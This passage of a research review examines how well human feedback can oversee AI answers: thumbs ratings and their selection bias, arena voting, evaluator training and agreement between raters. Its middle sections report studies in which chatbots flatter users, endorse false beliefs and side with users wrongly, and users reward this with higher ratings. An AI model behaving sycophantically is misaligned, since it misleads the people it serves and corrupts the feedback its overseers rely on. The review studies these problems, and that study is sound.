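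The best evidence that the decoder relied on more than simple image features comes from Moshel and colleagues, who also showed the faces upside down. This kept the visual details but disrupted the way people normally process faces, and the decoder could no longer distinguish realistic fakes from real faces. But the brain could respond to an unusual arrangement of eyes and mouth without assessing whether the face is real. If the decoder and people's judgements drew on the same evaluation, the decoder might also be expected to do better on the fakes that people tended to judge correctly. Moshel and colleagues found such a link for cruder fakes but not for realistic ones.

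Even a weak reaction to physical features could be useful if combined across many people. If 1,001 viewers each gave an independent reading that was right 52.1% of the time, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. But software can look for physical differences in an image or sound directly.

False statements are different because they can look just like true ones. The word "twelve" looks the same in a correct dose and a dangerous one. To react to the error, the reader's brain has to compare the sentence with something the reader knows.

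Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena (2022), in *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News*, showed people real and fake news articles as plain black text in the same style, which removed most of the physical clues. They found no significant difference in EEG between real and fake articles, and their classifiers did no better than guessing. They contrast this with earlier studies of fake websites and paintings, in which brain activity differed although people could barely tell real from fake. The pattern fits the explanation that the brain responds to physical clues, but the evidence is limited because their simple consumer headset could easily miss a subtle response.

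Which errors EEG could reveal also depends on what the reader knows. Zhu and colleagues chose a task that needed little background knowledge, and their participants had just seen the photograph, so many of the misses were probably lapses of attention or memory. The man with the headache doesn't know the maximum dose, but a tired doctor who skims the same answer does, and her brain might register the conflict even if she approves the answer. None of these studies tested experts reading about their own subject.

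### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could make the same sentence true for some people and false for others. For example, they could show half the participants a photograph of three dogs and the other half a photograph of four, then have everyone read "Three dogs are running on the beach". Since everyone would read the same words, a decoder couldn't use the wording to tell true from false.

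The task would also have to be hard enough to produce many misses, perhaps by showing each photograph for only half a second. Someone who read 400 false sentences over several sessions and missed 40% of them would provide 160 missed errors instead of 7. The researchers would train the decoder on caught errors and accurate sentences, then test whether it gave missed errors higher scores than accurate sentences the person had also accepted. Because the person accepted both kinds of sentence, the decoder couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer they gave.

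Participants should also rate how confident they are. Someone who accepts a sentence but is only 55% sure has already reported doubt, and asking for a rating is much cheaper than recording EEG. The brain signal would add something only if it detected errors in the same sentences better than these ratings do.

For voices, researchers could run human recordings through the software that produces the final sound of an AI voice. If a decoder then classified them as AI, it would be detecting traces of the software.

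A final version could use medical statements and test beforehand which facts each participant knows. If missed errors produced a reaction only when the participant knew the relevant fact, EEG might help the tired doctor, but not the man with the headache. If they produced no reaction even then, and the study had enough misses to detect a small one, we would have little reason to expect EEG to catch factual errors that the overseer doesn't notice.

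## Thumbs, votes and other quick clicks

A thumbs-down doesn't need decoding, but it usually records only which button the user pressed and on which answer. For example, custom agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by default, and an analytics page totals them so that the agents' makers can gauge satisfaction and look for problems.

Some products also invite an explanation. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when clicking either thumb opened a comment box. Of these users, 76% said they had clicked a thumb, but only 29% said they had written a comment. Users also couldn't change their feedback after submitting it. If the man with the headache had given his table a thumbs-up and then read the packet, his approval of the twelve-tablet dose would have stayed in the data.

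### Who clicks

An often-quoted figure is that 1% to 3% of users give feedback, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts people, conversations or answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives counts for a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing some 36,000 turns. They clicked a thumb on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Those conversations could have come from as many as about 120 developers, nearly a third of the group, or from only a few.

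An automated sentiment analysis of the developers' ordinary messages labelled about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, together more than 13 times the number of turns with a thumb rating. Rates for consumer chatbots may differ, because these were professionals in the middle of a task, and Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests.

People who click the thumbs also differ from other users. In the ChatGPT survey, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, though the association was weak. About half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Among 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was that they hadn't known they could. The survey can't show how common clicking is, because Cooper and Zafiroglu deliberately recruited people who had given feedback.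 But if some people click nearly every time and most never do, a small group could supply most of a product's ratings.

How users feel about an answer also affects whether they click. Suppose users are happy with 8,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. If they rate 1% of the answers they like and 5% of those they dislike, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although users were happy with 80% of the answers.

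Collecting more clicks wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a much worse chatbot could produce the same 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. This would happen if its users liked 44% of its answers and clicked on 1.8% of all answers, whether or not they liked them. To tell the two chatbots apart, the developer needs to know how likely happy and unhappy users each are to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested a correction on simulated clicks. They took a public dataset of AI answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the users' true opinions, and made clicks more likely for some topics and opinions than for others. The uncorrected share of positive ratings missed the true share by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strongly they skewed the clicks. Their best statistical model grouped conversations by topic and came within 4 to 13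 points, but it needed rough information about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Similar models without this information missed by 22 to 33 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that developers can read both quantities off their existing feedback, which seems optimistic. In the example above, the developer sees 1.25 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, but unhappy users are five times as likely to click. Surveying a random sample of users, including people who don't normally click, would be more direct. The paper also mentions a real product with 34% positive ratings and a true figure of 83%, but this example comes from the authors' own earlier filing.

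Developers can still learn from changes in the ratings if clicking habits stay the same. If users of the first chatbot become happy with 90% of its answers, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and the positive share rises from 44% to 64%. Thumbs can therefore be useful in an A/B test even when the percentages are misleading. But even a perfect correction for who clicks would recover only what all users would have clicked, so everyone who believed the twelve-tablet dose would still count as satisfied.

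### How arenas turn votes into rankings

Public arenas avoid some of this sparsity because people visit them to compare models. Liu and colleagues describe the website Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters a request and ranks the answers from two anonymous models. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote. But the visitors aren't a random sample of users, and their requests tend to be shorter than everyday ones, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks.

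The Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Software gives each model a single score, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A model that beats another in 60% of votes has odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a lead of about 70 points.

The scores can also be used to compare models that have rarely been compared directly. If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, multiplying the odds gives a prediction that A will beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time. This works well only if one ordering fits most requests and voters. If A is best at coding and C is best at poetry, a single score for each model hides the difference, so the Arena also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of request.

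Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the Arena, studied this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added terms for the length of the answers and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the model becomes:

log odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) + similar terms for formatting

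Here γ represents how much extra length sways voters. The software can estimate it separately from the models' scores because each model's answers vary in length.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are usually longer. If the typical difference in length multiplies A's odds of winning by 1.3, the adjusted odds are 1.5 divided by 1.3, or about 1.15. A would then win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length, and its lead would shrink from about 70 Elo points to 25.

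Length had the largest effect of the features studied. Some models' rankings changed substantially after the adjustment. GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The Arena has since made style-adjusted scores its default.

The adjustment can discount real quality along with padding. An answer may be longer because it explains why a new headache with jaw pain needs urgent treatment, but the formula discounts its length anyway. The formula also can't correct for features that nobody has measured. If two answers are equally long and neat, and one agrees with the man that he has a migraine, controlling for style won't remove the advantage it gains by agreeing.

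### Approval for agreeable answers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what users reward with a thumbs-up in real conversations. The researchers searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude for three ways an AI might disempower people: encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements that users should make for themselves, or taking over personal decisions in ways that don't fit the user's values.

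Claude Opus 4.5 classified each conversation's potential for the three problems on a four-level scale from none to severe. For instance, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, or write every message in a romantic relationship. Conversations classified as moderate or severe for any of the three had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations.

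"Potential" matters here, because the classifier looked for conversations that could disempower someone, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened:

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three problems | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
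| Signs of a moral judgement that didn't fit the user's values | Substantially lower |
| Signs of an action that didn't fit the user's values | Substantially lower |

The signs in the last two rows often included regret, such as a user writing that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who had adopted a false belief usually didn't know it was false. The thumbs therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users recognise, and unrecognised harm may even get a thumbs up.

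These results depend on the classifier. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated mild and the classifier rated moderate counts as close agreement, even though only the moderate rating would have flagged it. The thumbs applied to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant, and people who seek reassurance might rate any assistant more generously. The pattern appeared across all subject areas, so differences between topics are unlikely to explain it.

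Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, the most common severe problem, potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who gives ratings could explain some of the rise. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users complain about them less often, so other conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

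The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then checked which ones the reward model preferred. Selecting those answers didn't much change the share that were disempowering. The reward model thus lacked the strong preference for disempowering answers that the raw thumbs data might suggest, but it wasn't a reliable safeguard against them either.

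*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that compared how people rate different answers to the same kind of problem. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o.

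In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher and their intention to use the AI again 13% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more. But after discussing their own conflict with it, people were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who had used the other version. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%.

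This preference may come partly from a dislike of being condemned. For the conversations about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. An assistant that did this regardless of the facts would also be biased, but against the participant. Nobody checked who had been right in those conflicts, so the ratings don't show that people preferred a wrong answer.

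In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Including a neutral assistant makes the comparison fairer, and all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

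People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. A click on the preferred assistant may therefore reflect how the conversation felt, while a developer reads it as a judgement of the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), which a rating at the end of each chat wouldn't measure.

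### Limits to the appeal of flattery

More agreement doesn't always lead to more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without persona instructions and with instructions for three different personas. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement but stayed respectful. Of the two sycophantic personas, one was gently supportive and the other agreed even when the user was wrong.

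All four versions answered 53–54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. They differed much more when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9% accuracy, the default with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the objective persona an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also rated the objective persona less respectful than the other three. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

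One explanation is that the default model was already agreeable enough. On one benchmark, it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral model. Developers may therefore lose approval by removing this tendency but gain none by increasing it.

The study measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so it doesn't show that people preferred inaccurate answers. The policy questions had no agreed correct answer, and participants never saw the test in which the personas differed in accuracy. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they changed agreement and conversational style together, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner. If style explains the lower ratings, a developer could fix much of the problem by making an accurate assistant warmer.

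In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. People with the objective persona expanded their drafts the most, but an LLM grader's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between the groups. This may be because the emails were easy to write. Harder tasks might show more clearly whether people benefit from criticism they don't enjoy.

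### What users can judge

Users sometimes notice flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from July to December 2025. Some users noticed stock praise at the start of nearly every answer. Others reworded a question and caught ChatGPT reversing its position, or compared its answer with those of other models, books or web searches. One user pitched deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

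Much of this took more effort than a quick click. Someone who invents a bad idea to see whether a model will object is designing a small test. The researchers also searched for posts with words related to flattery, so they mostly found people who had already noticed it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the sycophantic AI as when describing the other one. Some called the sycophantic AI's answers fair or unbiased.

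A thumbs-down can still be informative, particularly when users can check the answer. Thirty-two of the Google developers' turns had both a thumbs rating and a message that the software classified as positive or negative. The two tended to agree, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. This sample is small and excludes neutral messages. It also shows only that users were consistent, since the same person can give a correct answer a thumbs-down and then complain about it. But developers can use clicks to find conversations that deserve a closer look, without assuming every complaint is right. Nam and colleagues suggest using sentiment this way.

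Thumbs can also help make models more factually accurate. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers and other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make false statements. The reports were useful because some users knew the subject or had checked the answer. Such feedback can cover obscure topics that a small team of reviewers would not think to test.

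Users are usually the best judges of matters of taste. If someone finds an answer too long or a joke unfunny, a trained reviewer has little basis for saying they are wrong. The same may apply to some requests for reassurance. Noshin and colleagues describe users dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health who sought affirming answers and valued the emotional support. Such a user is a good judge of whether the conversation was comforting, but may not know whether it was safe to stop taking a medicine.

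Many answers involve both taste and fact, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates them together. A thumbs-up from the man with the headache would be good evidence that the format suited him, but not that the dose was right. OpenAI similarly inferred quality from users' liking when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Fast and considered choices

People may also want different things when they have time to think. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that snap decisions are more prejudiced than deliberate ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions will show more prejudice than its users would endorse on reflection. In a laboratory experiment, more automatic choices seemed to produce more biased algorithms.

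They then compared two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States and India. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they usually think more before adding a friend. The researchers found that the News Feed algorithm favoured posts by friends from the user's own racial or religious group. For example, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends. They detected no such bias in the algorithm that recommends new friends. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that speed caused the difference, but it is consistent with the experiment.

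Milli, Carroll and colleagues found a related gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared tweets from a chronological feed with those that Twitter's algorithm selected, largely by predicting clicks, likes and replies, and asked users about both. The algorithm showed users more angry tweets and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users liked its selections slightly more overall, but they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose.

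The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but may have reinforced echo chambers by favouring tweets from the user's own political side. Considered choices have biases too, and people asked to reflect don't necessarily seek out views they disagree with.

Chatbot clicks fall between these cases because they are deliberate but quick. Asking people to pause before clicking might reduce the influence of a pleasant opening sentence or neat formatting. It probably wouldn't remove the appeal of agreement, since most participants in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic assistant after talking to all three.

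A longer delay before the rating could help catch some factual errors, if people learned something in the meantime. If the man with the headache rated the assistant's answer the next day, after reading the packet, he might give it a thumbs-down for the dose.

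## How evaluators are trained and what training changes

If the man with the headache read the packet before rating the answer, he would have a standard to compare the answer with. Trained evaluators start with such a standard, and the projects that employ them add steps to help different evaluators apply it the same way.

### How a project produces a trained judgement

Most project teams first select evaluators by their qualifications or test results. They then write guidelines that define each criterion and explain what earns each score. For the paracetamol question, a rubric might give points for stating the maximum daily dose, advising urgent medical care and putting the times in a table.

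Narrow criteria like these seem to give more consistent results than broad ones. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) ranked doctors and two AI systems on simulated consultations. In ten cases, two different actors played the patient, so the researchers could check whether the two rankings matched. For criteria written for the particular case, the rank correlation was between 0.545 and 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings. Rankings on several general criteria, including how clearly the doctor explained things, were much less consistent. Part of the gap may come from what was being judged, since clarity is more a matter of opinion than whether the doctor asked about a symptom.

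Evaluators can also mark specific errors instead of giving one overall score. For each error, they highlight the passage, name the type of error and rate its severity. Suppose two physicians each give the paracetamol answer 2 out of 5, one because of the dose and the other because of the missed diagnosis. Their scores agree, although each physician missed a dangerous fault that the other noticed. If they had marked the errors, the project team would have known about both faults.

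Before the main work, evaluators usually rate the same examples separately and then discuss where they differed. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors rated five sessions with a voice assistant on eight criteria, discussed their disagreements with a moderator, and then rated 209 sessions. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared seven annotators with three experts before and after a workshop. This comparison shows whether the annotators moved towards the experts' standard, not just towards one another.

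The benefit can take several rounds to appear. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. They completed four practice rounds, with a discussion after each, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.50, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67. It was 0.64 in the main task, so most of the gain lasted. But the researchers also revised the guidelines between rounds, which may explain some of the improvement. In the main task, the annotators worked from software suggestions, which could have raised their agreement.

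Many projects test evaluators on examples with known answers. *MENLO* (2025), which studied how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, retrained anyone who scored below 80%. Many weak evaluators will pass such a test if it is short. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% on a ten-question test, but only an 8% chance on a fifty-question one.

People can also become careless after they pass. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) therefore checked each evaluator's speed and agreement with others after every batch. It discarded the work of people who failed these checks and had others redo about 360 responses.

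Test items with known answers can also expose people who approve everything. For *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write clinical notes, a clinician reviewed 16 suspected faults and judged all 16 genuine. The faults may all have been real, or the clinician may have tended to agree with whatever the audit suggested. Including a few invented faults can help distinguish these explanations.

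Finally, two people often rate the same item independently, and a discussion or a third person settles any disagreement (adjudication). If each reviewer catches 70% of wrong doses and their misses are independent, both will catch 49% of the errors, only one will catch 42%, and both will miss 9%. Adjudication can recover the 42% but not the 9%, because the reviewers don't disagree about those. If their shared training leads them to overlook the same kind of error, both will miss more than 9%.

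Adjudicators can have many disagreements to resolve. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to rate AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care. Before adjudication, their scores were identical 48.7% of the time and within one point 88.8% of the time. They agreed exactly on the use of medical jargon in 90% of cases, but on the accuracy of the diagnosis in only 25%. Picking scores at random would produce exact agreement about 17% of the time.

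### Professionals grading professional work

OpenAI combined many of these steps for GDPval, a benchmark that tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. It recruited professionals to write tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks.

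OpenAI chose its task reviewers from these professionals. At first, its researchers read every task to identify people who consistently wrote good ones, then trained those people to review others' tasks. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who chose and mentored more reviewers. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, while researchers continued to spot-check the results.

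Professionals from the relevant occupation graded 220 of the tasks. They read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by AI models and a human expert. Some graders could probably guess who or what had produced the work, because the Grok model occasionally referred to itself by name.

The graders ranked whole pieces of work, but they also had to justify their choices in detail, which revealed reasons for the losses that the rankings alone wouldn't have. When the researchers grouped these justifications by topic, GPT-5 turned out to have lost mainly because of formatting, while the other models they analysed lost most often because they didn't follow instructions.

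Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a task, which would cost $86 at typical wages for their occupations. Producing the work took a human expert 404 minutes and cost $361, so checking it took about a quarter as long as doing it. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Even at an hour each, the resulting 1,980 comparisons per model would take about 2,000 hours of professional time.

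The researchers scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, so if one prefers the model's work and the other calls it a tie, their agreement is 50%. Agreement averaged 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between an automated grader and the humans. Two people who chose winners by tossing a coin would average 50%.

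Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts examine cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human. These experts preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's work. A simple win rate hides these differences because it counts a dangerous diagnosis and a slightly untidy spreadsheet as one loss each.

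### What practice in evaluation adds

GDPval can't show how much of its graders' performance came from training, because they also had years of experience and plenty of time. Workplace psychologists have studied the effect of training more directly by comparing trained and untrained people who rate the same employees, often from video.

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, distinguished four kinds of training. Rater error training warns people about common biases, such as letting a good first impression affect every score. Performance dimension training explains the criteria, and behavioural observation training gives people practice in noticing and remembering what someone did. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give all raters the same idea of what good and bad performance look like.

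In a typical frame-of-reference session, raters learn what each criterion covers and see examples of strong and weak performance. They then rate a practice example, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss the differences. For AI answers, a trainer might show that a polite reply recommending a dangerous dose should score high for tone but low for safety, so that raters learn to score the two separately.

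Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that frame-of-reference training made raters more accurate. Woehr and Huffcutt found an effect size of 0.83, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found 0.50. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports both figures. An effect size of 0.50 means that trained raters were better by half a standard deviation, so the average trained rater was more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. For an effect size of 0.83, this rises to about 80%. The lower estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on more than four times as many studies.

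According to Roch and colleagues, one of the accuracy measures that training improved most was whether raters put people in the right order on each criterion. This suggests that training does more than make raters stricter, because taking a point off every score wouldn't change the order.

Warning people about biases is less dependable. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that this approach, called rater error training, reduces the biases it targets but can make ratings less accurate. For instance, a reviewer who has learned to distrust long answers might penalise useful detail. The Arena's adjustment for length can have the same effect.

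"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. If the experts overlooked a fault, a trainee who also overlooks it will count as accurate. Frame-of-reference training can therefore pass on the trainers' tendency to miss certain faults as well as their skill.

It is also unclear which part of the training produces its effects. *Rater training*, a study that tested the parts separately, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training content increased agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. A project could therefore hold calibration meetings, see its kappa rise and wrongly conclude that its evaluators had become better at finding errors.

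Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' experiments with 85 students and 42 employees also suggest that practice improves observation. Participants became better at noticing events in a short film each time they were tested, whatever kind of training they received. However, the groups that received all four kinds of training gave ratings of task performance closest to those of experts, so the content of the training may help when the four kinds are combined.

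Training can have weaker results outside the laboratory. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how doctors assess trainees, calls the results of rater training "often disappointing". It suggests that courses tend to teach raters how to use a form while ignoring their existing ideas about good performance. Experienced professionals who evaluate AI will have such ideas too, and a quiz on the guidelines may not change them.

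### Five minutes of training on AI faces

A test with objectively correct answers avoids relying on experts' scores. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people, including 283 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some received about five minutes of training, in which they saw fake faces with visible flaws, such as badly rendered hair or a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, practised on ten trials with feedback, and then looked at the flawed examples again.

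In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Untrained people with typical abilities identified 31% of the fakes, and trained ones identified 51%. Super-recognisers identified 41% without training and 64% with it.

But people can catch more fakes simply by calling more faces fake. Gray and colleagues used two standard measures to distinguish this from actual improvement. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone can tell fake from real, and 0 is no better than guessing. The second, C, measures how reluctant they are to call a face fake, and 0 means they favor neither answer.

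Training changed both c and d′. The value of c was 0.34 in untrained typical viewers and 0.32 in untrained super-recognisers, but close to 0 in both trained groups, so training made people more suspicious. Untrained typical viewers had a d′ of −0.49, which means they tended to find fakes more convincing than real faces. Trained typical viewers, with a d′ of −0.07, did not show this tendency but were still only guessing. Among super-recognisers, d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it, which is clearly better than guessing.

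The third column below shows how often each group called a real face fake, estimated from the averages of d′ and C. These estimates could be off by a few points. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which people saw a real face and a fake side by side and had to choose the fake.

| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake (estimate) | Correct choices between two faces |
|---|---|---|---|
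| Typical viewers, untrained | 31% | 46% | 42% |
| Typical viewers, trained | 51% | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 64% |

If typical viewers had become more suspicious without getting better at telling real faces from fakes, they would have caught about 40% of the fakes and called about 60% of the real faces fake. By this estimate, suspicion explains roughly half of their gain in the first experiment. It also explains roughly half of the super-recognisers' gain, but they got better at telling the faces apart, so they caught many more fakes without calling more real faces fake.

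Being more suspicious couldn't help in the second experiment, because one of the two faces was always fake. Trained people still did better than untrained ones, but the gain was smaller than in the first experiment, and typical viewers did no better than guessing even after training.

The trained groups also took much longer to answer. In the first experiment, typical viewers took 1.6 seconds without training and 3.0 seconds with it, and super-recognisers took 2.2 and 4.3 seconds. So some of the improvement could come from looking longer. Within most groups, slower people were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation, but they were more accurate among trained typical viewers in the first experiment. Giving an untrained group the same minimum viewing time would help settle the question.

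This training also relied on flaws that newer image generators may not produce. Gray and colleagues cite experiments with blended passport photographs in which training helped only when obvious flaws remained. They haven't tested how long the effects of their own training last, though they mention another programme whose effects lasted at least 20 days.

Training people to review AI answers raises the same measurement problem. Reviewers who flag more wrong doses after a course may have learned to recognise them, or may just be flagging more doses overall, so the project also has to test them on correct answers.

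### When trained people disagree

Training can bring evaluators closer to a standard only if one exists. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals on criteria such as innovativeness and market size. When some experts scored proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The others moved by one point, some up and some down. The 37.5% could be as few as three scores out of eight, so the exact figure means little.

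Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Adding the expert's written criteria to information about their background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The researchers suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words, which would limit what written guidelines can convey. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and a stronger model might have made better use of them.

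Lin and colleagues argue that experts who disagree may be applying different but reasonable standards. This is plausible when experts judge innovativeness, where forcing agreement could discard useful opinions, but much less plausible when they judge a maximum dose. Projects therefore need to know which criteria have a correct answer before deciding whether to settle a disagreement or record both views.

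Clinicians' overall impressions can vary a great deal too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes. When one clinician rated overall quality, differences between the answers accounted for 15% of the variation in scores for chatbot answers and 4.5% for answers by other clinicians. The rest came from differences between raters and random error. Averaging three clinicians' ratings raised these shares to 35% and 12.5%, and reaching 80% for the chatbot answers would take about 22 clinicians. However, the shares would also be low if all the answers were about equally good, even if the clinicians differed only slightly.

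A detailed rubric reduces the room for disagreement but doesn't remove it. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), groups of 90 and 45 physicians applied the same rubrics to answers in Chinese, making 82,500 matched decisions per group. Agreement was substantial overall but weaker for some answers. These often sounded reasonable but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Suppose the rubric in the headache case asks whether the answer advises urgent care, and the answer says "see a doctor soon". One physician might accept this and another might not, even if they agree about the medicine.

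Trained annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to label how speakers in TED talks expressed feelings and opinions. Their agreement on the categories ranged from about zero to 0.54 on a scale similar to kappa. In talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well on which sentences contained an evaluation, but agreement was low when the researchers added an experienced linguist's labels.

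Imamovic and colleagues attribute the unreliable labels to fatigue, limited English, gaps in the guidelines and a lack of discussion between annotators, among other things. The study shows that a semester of training isn't enough by itself to make people's labels reliable. The task may still be teachable, because most of these problems are fixable.

### Faults outside the guidelines

Guidelines help reviewers look for particular faults, but they can also draw attention away from others. If the rubric for the headache question covers only dose, format and tone, a physician might give full marks to an answer with the right dose and a neat table. She knows enough to question the migraine diagnosis, but she may not do so because the rubric doesn't cover it and she has more answers to score.

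Gray and colleagues' results may hint at this effect. In the experiment with two faces, trained typical viewers did worse than untrained ones on 28 of the 80 images. They may have been looking for bad teeth and hair and overlooked something else. But each figure rests on only about 60 answers, so chance could explain many of these declines.

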